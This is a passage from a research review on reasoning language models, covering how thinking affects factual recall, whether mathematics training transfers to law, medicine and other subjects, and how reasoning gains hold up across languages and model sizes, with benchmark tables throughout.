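A model can invent some of the intermediate facts it uses to reach an answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact extracted from the reasoning traces with a model that could search the web, then sorted the traces by whether all their facts were true. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

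Hard questions could produce both invented facts and wrong answers, so the team also compared traces for the same question. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after true ones and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Random variation in the scores also flattens such a line, so the slopes are not conclusive. A simulation they ran for another purpose gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Choosing only traces that stated facts raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and requiring all the facts to be true raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. Avoiding invented facts thus added 1.1 and 1.4 points when every question counted equally. Invented facts probably mislead the model, but most of the 15- and 39-point gaps seem to come from the difficulty of the questions.

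Thinking can also make a model get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without thinking. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking changed 11.74% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.50% from right to wrong, a net gain of 4.2 points. Across all five sizes tested, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the net gain was between 3.7 and 6.9 points, and 5% to 8% of answers changed from right to wrong. Some of these reversals may be chance, because a model that samples its words can give different answers on two runs in the same mode. But the reasoning traces for answers that became wrong often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure", which suggests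 that the model had the right answer and abandoned it while thinking.

### Thinking longer

Zhao and colleagues varied how long 14 reasoning models thought before answering factual questions. The questions came from SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric (based on what people commonly want to know) and FRAMES (which combines several facts in each question). For most models, accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest and was no more accurate. Gemini 2.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose by over 6 points when its thinking budget increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smallest budgets cut its reasoning short. It did not improve further at 2,048 tokens.

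Longer thinking did change how often some models gave false answers, mostly by changing how often they answered at all. Most of them were told to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. From the lowest to the highest effort, the share of SimpleQA questions with a false answer rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. In gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers, but in 93.1% of the cases where a false answer disappeared, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

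In one trace, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of that year, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also found that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The high-effort traces were over eight times as long on average, so the wrong answer probably did not appear after fewer tokens, but the model had far more text left in which to repeat and defend it.

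This is the closest evidence on facts that a model has stored wrongly. Longer thinking would probably make such an error worse, because it may bring up related facts that support the false one. But the trace about the year 2005 could equally have begun as a guess about a missing fact, and none of these experiments separates wrongly stored facts from missing ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) examines thinking when knowledge is absent. Reasoning models made things up more often than non-reasoning models, but a larger thinking budget did not raise the rate. gpt-oss-20b made things up less often at medium effort than at low effort, although many of the longer traces hit the token limit before they finished.

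Switching thinking on and making it longer are different changes, so these results don't necessarily contradict those of Gekhman and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues tested both. The table shows how results on SimpleQA changed when they switched thinking on at a low setting. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of attempted questions that the model got right.

| Model | Right answers, off → on | False answers, off → on | Right when it answered, off → on |
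|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

GPT-5 (whose "off" setting is a minimal effort level) gained 21.3 points from an average of 477 thinking tokens, and little from thinking longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points, but largely by answering more questions at about the same success rate. The two Qwen models gained no accuracy on SimpleQA, perhaps because their weights lack most of the facts it tests, but they gained 9 to 10 points on FRAMES, which requires combining facts. Much of the benefit to recall seems to come from a short period of thinking, which also fits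 the decline with very long filler.

In mathematics, too, longer thinking first raises accuracy and then lowers it, at least when researchers force a model to continue. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) raised a small model's accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3% by extending its average trace from 385 to 1,100 tokens, but accuracy fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

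The flat curve for factual questions is not universal, however. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open-weight models, gives accuracy with thinking off and at two levels of effort:

| Model and test | Off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, SimpleQA-Verified | 23.1% | 28.9% | 34.1% |
| V4 Pro, SimpleQA-Verified | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| V4 Flash, Chinese SimpleQA | 71.5% | 73.2% | 78.9% |
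| V4 Pro, Chinese SimpleQA | 75.8% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

Nearly all of V4 Pro's gain on SimpleQA-Verified came from raising effort from high to maximum, which added 11.7 points. Switching thinking on added 1.2 points. With 1,000 questions, the 1.2-point gain could easily be chance, but the 11.7-point gain is much too large to be. Some of the gain may come from guessing more often when the model doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that at maximum effort, 94% of V4 Pro's responses that were not correct were false answers, and the rest were partial answers or refusals to answer. For V4 Flash, the figure was 96%. Without the same figures at lower effort, we can't tell how much guessing contributed.

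Newer models look more like those that Zhao and colleagues tested. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a factual test covering fields such as law, health and software, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77% at high effort, 78% at the next level and 79% at the maximum. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, gained one point between the top two levels in Artificial Analysis' results from September. Thinking can't be turned off in Fable 5.2, so its scores show only the effect of extra effort.

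### Training recall directly

Reasoning training rewards traces that solve mathematics problems. If recalling a fact takes a different kind of trace, models trained this way may think poorly on factual questions. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, looked for signs of this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. A model that already thinks as well as it can should not need the reminder. Adding it raised scores on trivia and search-engine questions by an average of 0.8 points, while scores on competition mathematics fell slightly for three of the models. The fourth, GPT-5.2, also improved by 1.2 points in mathematics, so the results are at best weak evidence that the models think less well on factual questions than on mathematics.

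Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They took gpt-oss-20b and applied reinforcement learning with TriviaQA questions in place of mathematics, rewarding correct answers and leaving the trace unmarked. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also rose on datasets the model had not trained on, by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which collects real Google searches, and by 2.1 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. (These figures come from a lenient marking scheme. Under exact matching, TriviaQA accuracy rose by 27.1 points, much of which must be the model learning to give its answer in the expected form.)

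The traces grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average but did not become noticeably better reasoned. Where training had fixed an error, the model often just stated the right answer sooner. The training may therefore have improved recall itself, without the trace contributing to the improvement.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested that possibility by training three non-reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer without a reasoning trace. They again rewarded only correct answers, and they removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 6 to 11 points, about as much as Ma and Hewitt had achieved with thinking. On Natural Questions it rose by 13 to 16 points, for instance from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Prompting the untrained models to reason step by step gave smaller and less reliable gains. Part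 of the gain from training may again come from learning what kind of answer is expected in a dataset, but training on one dataset also improved accuracy on others, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Training mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. Yang and colleagues had sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the questions a model initially got wrong, training corrected its answers to about 52% of those where 9 to 16 of the samples had been right, and 6–13% of those where none had. With one or two attempts, a trained model often did as well as it had with 16 or 32 before training. At 256 attempts, the untrained model did nearly as well as the trained one.

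Ordinary mathematics-based training therefore seems to help recall as a side effect. It teaches the model to write before it answers, which provides extra computation and a chance to bring up related facts. But it doesn't reward finding the right fact, and a modest amount of training on trivia adds about ten more points. It also doesn't discourage reasoning that leads to a wrong answer when the model would have been right without thinking. Wang and colleagues address this by putting answers with and without thinking into the same group when they calculate the adjusted marks. Suppose four direct answers are all right, but only one of four answers with thinking is. The thinking answers alone average 0.25, so a wrong one falls 0.25 below the average. The mixed group averages 0.625, so the same wrong answer falls 0.625 below the average and training discourages it more. They report that this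 made two Qwen3 models more reliable on factual questions than training on thinking answers alone, without harming their mathematics.

None of this helped much on the hardest questions. On SimpleQA, Ma and Hewitt's model improved from 3.5% to 4.1%, and none of the three models that Yang and colleagues trained changed by as much as a percentage point. The models may lack the facts, but the training method could also explain the result, because a model learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer is wrong. After training, Yang and colleagues' models correctly answered some questions they had previously got wrong in all 128 attempts, so a long run of wrong answers does not prove that a model lacks the fact.

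## Whether training on mathematics carries over to other subjects

Reasoning training relies on mathematics because a program can mark the answers, but most of what people ask a model is not mathematics. Some of the skills a model learns this way, such as checking a result, noticing a contradiction and going back to try another approach, should help with a legal case as well as an equation. But the training also changes weights that store facts, which could damage the model's factual knowledge, and a model that has practised only on long solutions may stop giving short answers in the form the user asked for.

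A model that gains nothing in other subjects from mathematics training has not necessarily become worse at them. Suppose a model scores 70% on a law exam before the training. If it still scores 70% afterwards, the training did not carry over but did no harm, whereas a drop to 60% would be a loss. Only a comparison with the model before training can reveal such a loss. Switching a hybrid model's thinking on and off shows whether thinking helps with law, but not how the training affected the model, because both modes use the same trained weights.

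### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a measure of how much of a gain in mathematics carries over. They compared models on four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning (programming, science, planning and healthcare exams) and four "non-reasoning" tests (questions about a passage, instructions about form, common sense about time, and spotting invented statements). For each group g, they averaged the relative gains over its tests:

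ΔR(g) = average over tests in g of (trained score − original score) / original score.

The Transferability Index is that gain as a percentage of the gain in mathematics:

TI(g) = 100 × ΔR(g) / ΔR(mathematics).

If training raises mathematics scores from 40% to 60% (a relative gain of 50%) and other reasoning scores from 50% to 55% (a relative gain of 10%), the index for other reasoning is 20. A negative index means that scores in that group fell while mathematics scores improved.

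Huan and colleagues evaluated more than 20 published models and list the index for 15. For other reasoning, the index was positive for all 15 except the 7-billion-parameter s1.1, which scored −25.3. On the non-reasoning tests, it was negative for all nine distilled models, ranging from −3.1 for a DeepSeek model to −166.3 for the same s1.1, and positive for five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning.

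The two sets of models had different starting points, which may explain some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage. All six reinforcement-learning models came from base models, which have only learned to continue text and often fail to answer in the expected form. Seven of the nine distilled models came from models that had already been trained to follow instructions. A base model has more room to improve on a test of following instructions, whatever the training method.

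### Distillation against reinforcement learning

To remove that difference, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger Qwen model's correct solutions, including the thinking traces. The other was trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for right answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), using the same base model and nearly the same problems. The table gives scores in per cent, with the original experiment under 2025 and the repeat under 2026.

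| Test | 2025: base | 2025: distilled | 2025: RL | 2026: base | 2026: distilled | 2026: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
| Doctoral-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
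| Questions on a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 |
| Instructions about form (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Spotting invented statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |

In both experiments, distillation on mathematics improved science and planning but worsened programming and instruction following. Reinforcement learning improved science, planning and programming in both. In the repeat, however, it lowered the model's scores by 6.6 points on instructions about form and 6.7 on spotting invented statements, where the original experiment had found no loss.

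Some of these numbers probably measure the answers' format more than their content. Spotting an invented statement requires choosing between two labels, so guessing would get about half right. A score of zero suggests that the marking program found no label it could read. Cheng and colleagues marked CoQA by word overlap with a short reference answer, which penalises a long reply even when it is right.

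Test format can also inflate the apparent gains from training. In the 2025 experiment, the model scored 10.7% on planning before reinforcement learning, which seemed to add 54.7 points. In the repeat, the same model started at 54.3% and gained 11.8 points, so most of the 2025 gain may have come from how the test was set up. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar case in mathematics, in which a base model scored 13% on MATH-500 largely because it did not put its answers in the required template.

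The Transferability Index is especially sensitive to this because it divides by the original score. The published 2025 scores give an index for other reasoning of about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for distillation, although the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6. Without the planning test, the calculated figures drop to 15 and roughly zero. The index also becomes very large when the gain in mathematics is small. Huan and colleagues trained a third copy on solutions written with the teacher's thinking turned off. It improved only a little in mathematics, and its index for other reasoning was 741.5. Because of these two problems, the separate scores are a much better guide than the index.

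The distilled model probably kept most of what it knew but lost some of its ability to answer in a usable form. In the repeat, Cheng and colleagues scored a healthcare exam by the probabilities the model gave to each option, without letting it write anything. The score was 36.1% before training, 36.4% after distillation and 37.0% after reinforcement learning. The evidence is thin because the model did poorly on the exam even before training.

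Reinforcement learning changes a model less than distillation does, plausibly because it only strengthens answers the model already writes, while distillation pushes the model towards another model's prose. Huan and colleagues measured the change with KL divergence, which compares a trained model's probabilities for the next token with the original's. On prompts from IFEval, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after distillation from the short solutions. They also asked the models for an email resigning from a job, with a title in double angle brackets. Only 14 tokens in the reinforcement-learning model's response had changed rank relative to the original model, compared with 158 in a distilled model's response. Those 158 included several instances of "Wait", which is useful in a hard proof but not in a short email.

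### Why the same training helps one model and harms another

Cheng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been through instruction training. Reinforcement learning often affected Gemma and Qwen in opposite ways. Gemma got better at using software tools (43.3% to 52.6%) and slightly worse at science (38.1% to 35.9%) and planning (69.3% to 65.0%), while Qwen got worse at tools and better at the other two. Distillation gave Gemma poor results in almost every area. Its programming score fell from 30.5% to 8.9%, and even its MATH-500 score did not improve. The teacher was a Qwen model, and Cheng and colleagues think its style suited a Qwen student better.

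They explain the mixture of gains and losses with a simplified model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that solved mathematics problems more likely, and this preference spills over to other questions that the model represents in a similar way. For a new question, let S be the strategies that training favours and M the strategies that actually work. After long training, the probability of picking one that works becomes

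P(S and M) / P(S),

where P is the probability under the original model. Suppose the original model picks strategy A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%, and training favours A and C. If only A works on the new question, the chance of picking it rises from 40% to 67%. If only B works, it falls from 30% to zero.

The proof needs idealised assumptions, but the model's solutions partly fit its conclusion. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before reinforcement learning and 2.66 after. However, 12.7% of its responses after training used a strategy that appeared in none of its 16 responses to the same question before training. Those strategies may be new, or they may have been too rare to show up in 16 tries.

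Two other controlled studies favour reinforcement learning over distillation. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained two smaller Qwen models both ways on identical data and found broad improvement with reinforcement learning and occasional forgetting with distillation. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) measured separate skills after mathematics-only training. Distillation left some skills weaker than before, while reinforcement learning kept skill levels more even but brought little improvement outside mathematics.

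Performance in mathematics may also be unusually easy to improve. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on any of four subjects made Qwen3-4B-Base better at mathematics. Its science scores improved somewhat with training on other subjects, but its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly when it was trained on logic and puzzles. If this holds more widely, gains in mathematics are weak evidence that a model has learned to reason in general.

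### Long solutions and model size

The strongest case that distillation does carry over comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*. They tested two models, LIMO and s1.1, both distilled from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The original model already answers in the expected form, so learning the format is less likely to explain a gain. LIMO, which was trained on just 817 examples, all of them mathematical, beat the original model on all six tests outside mathematics. It rose from 65.4% to 73.1% on logic questions from LogiQA and from 26.4% to 44.5% on logic-grid puzzles. The s1.1 model improved on five of the six tests and lost 3.4 points on the other, which involved predicting what a program does.

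Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4o shorten the s1.1 solutions to about 419 tokens each and trained a new model on the same questions with the shortened solutions. This model did worse than the original Qwen on five of the six tests. Its score on predicting what a program does, for example, fell from 69.3% to 52.1%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the long solutions, with their checking and backtracking, rather than from seeing more mathematics.

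These findings fit the survey by Huan and colleagues better than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In the survey, LIMO has an index of 16.8 for other reasoning tests and −6.7 for non-reasoning tests, and the large s1.1 has 13.4 and −36.8. Zhou and colleagues tested logic, science and code, which all require reasoning, but did not test whether LIMO could still hold a conversation about a passage or keep to a word limit.

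Training on mathematics carries over less well in small models. In a second version of their experiment, Boizard and colleagues trained the students only on mathematics, using about 300,000 questions. As before, one student learned from answers with a reasoning trace and the other from answers without one. The table gives the reasoning advantage in points.

| Questions | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
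|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | −23.6 | −12.5 | −11.2 | −6.1 | −1.6 |
| General, multiple-choice | −14.9 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | −5.3 | +3.2 | +12.0 | +14.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | −8.2 | +2.2 | +7.0 | +8.4 | +7.6 |

A minus sign here means the student with traces did worse than the student without them, not that it got worse than before training. Both students saw the same mathematics questions, so Boizard and colleagues attribute the deficit to the reasoning format, not the subject. The judges again marked only final answers, so a reply should not have lost marks just for being long.

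At 0.5 billion parameters, the reasoning student was worse even at mathematics, so it had learned to reason badly and had no useful skill to transfer. The students from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters are more informative about transfer, because they gained in mathematics but still fell behind on open-ended general questions. At 14 billion, that deficit almost disappeared.

Broader training data also prevents most of the damage. On open-ended general questions, the smallest reasoning student scored 8.2% after mathematics-only training and 41.3% after training on general prompts. At 14 billion parameters, the scores were 69.2% and 74.2%. On general multiple-choice questions, the two largest students scored about the same, at 90.3% and 90.4%. A large model apparently needs little training outside mathematics to apply its reasoning to other subjects, at least on multiple-choice questions.

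### Results for s1 by subject

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, which found that s1's gains in mathematics extend to many languages, also tested s1 on other subjects using Global-MMLU, a translation of the 57-subject MMLU. The study compared s1 with the Qwen model it was built from, and compared s1's results at different thinking budgets.

More thinking helped mostly in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, where accuracy rose by 11.5 points when the budget increased from 500 to 8,000 tokens. Part of this gain must be recovery from having the model's reasoning cut off at 500 tokens. The next largest gain was 3.2 points, in business. In medicine, accuracy rose from 73.0% at 500 tokens to 73.8% at 4,000, then fell to 71.0% at 8,000. The last drop is small. If the answers were independent, it would take nearly 4,000 of them to tell a 2-point fall from chance.

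These figures show a lack of gain, but the s1 model also did worse than the original Qwen model in medicine, where its score fell by up to nearly 10 points in some languages. English and French were among those affected, so weak command of the language can't be the whole explanation. The s1 model did much better than Qwen in science and slightly better in business and social sciences.

The 1,000 training examples also probably didn't erase much medical knowledge. Very long thinking doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because medical accuracy was about as high at 500 tokens as it ever got. The training may have taught s1 to treat medical questions as problems to work out, and so to abandon answers that Qwen would have recalled directly. Nobody has tested this for s1, but it would match the changes from right to wrong answers that Wang and colleagues found on trivia.

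A simpler explanation for the contrast with science is that the s1 training set included science questions as well as mathematics, so a science exam is close to what the model was trained on.

### Cultural and local knowledge

Two tests of everyday cultural knowledge gave the opposite result to medicine. FORK has English questions about food customs around the world, and COPAL-ID has Indonesian questions about causes and effects that depend on local customs. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* reports that s1 did better than the original Qwen model on both. A larger thinking budget brought no further gain, and it made s1 substantially worse on FORK.

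Global-MMLU also labels questions that depend on a particular culture. In the humanities, s1's losses fell mostly on these questions, as expected if missing cultural knowledge were the main obstacle. In medicine, they fell mostly on the other questions, and in science s1 gained about equally on both kinds. Either cultural content matters less than the subject, or the labels are a poor guide to which questions a model can answer.

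Another weakness of translated exams is that they were originally written for English speakers. For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues had native speakers write 1,055 new questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. In one Spanish question, a traveller wants to be in Cancún for the Día de la Candelaria in 2026, with two full weekends on the beach, and asks which dates to fly. The model has to know that the holiday falls on 2 February and then work out which dates fit.

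Claude 4 Opus answered 33.9% of the questions correctly with thinking on and 29.0% with it off. This 4.9-point advantage is larger than its margin of error of about 4.0 points, which treats the two scores as independent. The table shows the advantage for each type of question, averaged over the three languages and weighted by number of questions.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking on | Advantage |
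|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and usage | 30.4% | 37.8% | +7.4 |
| Wordplay and riddles | 28.7% | 34.9% | +6.2 |
| Culture and tradition | 32.0% | 35.4% | +3.4 |
| Mathematics with local content | 24.5% | 28.0% | +3.5 |

The differences between question types are too small to rely on, since each advantage has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points. Still, the advantage is, surprisingly, no larger in mathematics than in the other types. A mathematics question may require knowing the value of an old Spanish unit of volume, and a model that gets the unit wrong will give a wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct. Fabbri and colleagues found errors of this kind in both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

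Fabbri and colleagues also translated the questions about mathematics and tradition into English. Models then scored about 10 points higher on the mathematics questions, apparently because they could recall the local facts more easily in English. Translation made little difference on average to scores on the tradition questions. They suspect that the models often lack these facts in any language, in which case thinking can't help retrieve them.

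The way the questions were chosen probably makes the advantage of reasoning models look smaller than it is in ordinary use. A question was kept only if at least three of five leading models, including reasoning models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, got it wrong. This removes many of the questions that models can easily solve by thinking.

### Law

Thinking seems to help more with building a legal argument than with finding a sentence in a contract. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested models on German law, mainly with exam cases that call for a full written solution. The solution has to name the rule, define its terms, apply each term to the facts and state the result, so it involves intermediate steps. The Thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored higher than the Instruct version, which shares its base model, in both comparisons, by 3.5 and 4.1 points.

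Those gains are modest, and the work is hard to mark. A language model graded it on a 100-point scale, and its scores correlated at 0.76 with those of human graders. Human graders also disagree a good deal with each other. In an earlier German study that Nagl and colleagues cite, 23 graders marked the same law exams, and the highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18.

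*LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that thinking also made most models more accurate at picking the better answer to Chinese legal questions.

*ContractEval* (2025) tested several Qwen3 models on finding risky clauses in commercial contracts, with thinking switched on and off. Thinking lowered the F1 scores of the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of relevant clauses a model finds with the share of its selections that are right. With thinking on, the wording of the extracted passages often overlapped more with the reference. *ContractEval* suggests that thinking led the models to include irrelevant clauses in a fairly simple search.

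*Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found a similar split outside law. Across 12 matched pairs, reasoning lowered the average F1 score for classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 91.5% to 86.7%, although the size of the effect varied widely. It raised the score for sorting comments by finer shades of emotion from 36.6% to 38.6%. Five of the pairs compare a distilled model with its original, so training may account for some of the loss on film reviews. Training cannot explain why the Qwen3 models in *ContractEval* were less accurate with thinking on, because they had the same weights, and so the same legal knowledge, in both modes.

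## How much of the advantage survives in other languages

A translated test changes the language of a question but mostly keeps its subject and difficulty. On such tests, reasoning models keep most of their advantage in most languages, and they often gain more points in low-resource languages than in English. They still score much lower in low-resource languages because the models they were built from started far behind. The main exceptions are very small models and models trained heavily on reasoning in only one or two languages.

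### School mathematics in eleven languages

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* gives the most detailed comparison of a matched pair. It tests s1-14B and the model it came from, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the school-mathematics test MGSM in English and ten other languages. The s1 model could use up to 8,000 thinking tokens. The table shows six of the eleven languages, and its last three columns are calculated from the scores.

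| Language | Qwen → s1 | Advantage | English gap, Qwen → s1 | Relative gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0% → 92.8% | +10.8 | | 13% | 60% |
| French | 67.6% → 85.2% | +17.6 | 14.4 → 7.6 | 26% | 54% |
| Chinese | 84.0% → 86.4% | +2.4 | −2.0 → 6.4 | 3% | 15% |
| Thai | 78.8% → 85.2% | +6.4 | 3.2 → 7.6 | 8% | 30% |
| Telugu | 50.8% → 59.6% | +8.8 | 31.2 → 33.2 | 17% | 18% |
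| Swahili | 40.4% → 55.6% | +15.2 | 41.6 → 37.2 | 38% | 26% |

Averaged over the ten languages other than English, the advantage is 10.0 points, almost as large as in English. French and Swahili gained the most of all eleven languages and Chinese the least, so the advantage doesn't simply follow the amount of training text. It also does little to close the gap between English and the other languages, which narrowed slightly for Swahili and widened slightly for Telugu and Thai.

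The French result looks odd. Qwen scored 11 points lower in French than in Thai, and Gemma 3 27B had a similar gap (72.4% against 84.4%). Something in the French questions or their marking probably lowers some models' scores. If so, part of the reasoning models' advantage in French has little to do with reasoning.

Relative percentages make the low-scoring languages look better than they should. Telugu gained fewer points than English, yet its relative gain is larger. The percentages are especially misleading for the smallest pair in the study, at 1.5 billion parameters. Its 433% relative gain in Telugu was a rise from 3 right answers out of 250 to 16, and its 20% loss in Swahili was a fall from 5 right answers to 4. But measured by the share of errors removed, the 14-billion-parameter s1 did much worse in Swahili and Telugu than in English.

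With 250 questions per language, the 95% margin of error is about 5.7 points for the English advantage and 8.7 for the Swahili one, assuming the two models' scores are independent. So both advantages are real, but the difference between them could easily be chance. The Thai advantage is slightly smaller than its margin of 6.7 points.

### Model size

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it further on 100,000 of R1's solutions. They translated the questions and final solutions but left the reasoning in English. They then gave the model the 30 problems of AIME 2024 in 55 languages and raised its thinking budget from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The English score rose by 20 points, or six problems.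 Scores in the other languages rose by an average of 1.94 points, and in a few, such as Latvian and Romanian, they fell.

Son and colleagues warned that much larger models, of 70 billion parameters or more, might behave differently. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* puts that threshold at about 3 billion. Raising s1's budget from 500 to 8,000 tokens improved scores in languages other than English by 9.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

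Size is a good explanation for the small gain at 1.5 billion parameters, because the s1 models of different sizes took the same test. The difficulty of the test may also have contributed to what Son and colleagues found, since AIME problems are far harder than school mathematics. Son and colleagues also tried another way of using extra computation, in which a model writes several answers and a second model picks the best. On easier competition problems, this helped across languages with models of both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On the AIME, going from two answers to eight raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 20.0% to 36.7% in English but brought no clear gain in most other languages. Son and colleagues suggest that the models rarely wrote a good answer in those languages, so the second model had few good answers to choose from. A hard test could limit the benefit of longer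 thinking in the same way.

The size threshold also concerns longer thinking, which is different from reasoning training. The next table gives the reasoning advantage at all five model sizes, calculated from the MGSM scores. Qwen's prompt contained only the question in the first two columns of figures, and also included eight worked examples in English in the last two. Both comparisons use the same s1 scores.

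| Size | English | Ten other languages | English, Qwen with examples | Ten other languages, Qwen with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +0.8 | +10.4 | −3.2 | +3.7 |
| 3B | +8.0 | +9.0 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| 7B | +10.8 | +10.4 | +2.4 | +8.9 |
| 14B | +10.8 | +10.0 | +5.2 | +7.6 |
| 32B | +10.8 | +8.8 | +5.2 | +7.6 |

Without examples in the prompt, s1 beat Qwen by about ten points outside English at every size. But the smallest Qwen model was a poor baseline. It averaged 2,992 tokens per question without examples, compared with 1,100 with them, probably because it often rambled or failed to stop. The comparison with examples seems fairer. In that comparison, s1's advantage outside English was about twice as large for models with at least 7 billion parameters as for smaller ones, and it was at least as large as the advantage in English at every size. A better prompt could apparently give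 Qwen some of what had looked like a reasoning advantage in English.

The effect of model size is clearest in Swahili. From the smallest model to the largest, s1's advantage over Qwen without examples was −0.4, 1.2, 8.0, 15.2 and 12.8 points. Qwen itself scored 2.0%, 9.2%, 13.6%, 40.4% and 54.0%. English reasoning training may therefore help only if a model can already understand a fair share of the questions. Telugu fits this explanation less well, because the 3-billion-parameter model gained 9.2 points from a starting score of 7.6%.

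### Languages lost in distillation

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several Qwen2.5 models, using 800,000 examples in English and Chinese. On MGSM, the two largest did slightly better than Qwen2.5-Instruct in English and very badly in Swahili and Telugu:

| Model | English | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 82.0% | 40.4% | 50.8% |
| s1-14B | 92.8% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| R1-distilled 14B | 83.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
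| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 84.0% | 54.0% | 56.4% |
| s1-32B | 94.8% | 66.8% | 65.6% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 85.2% | 38.0% | 14.4% |

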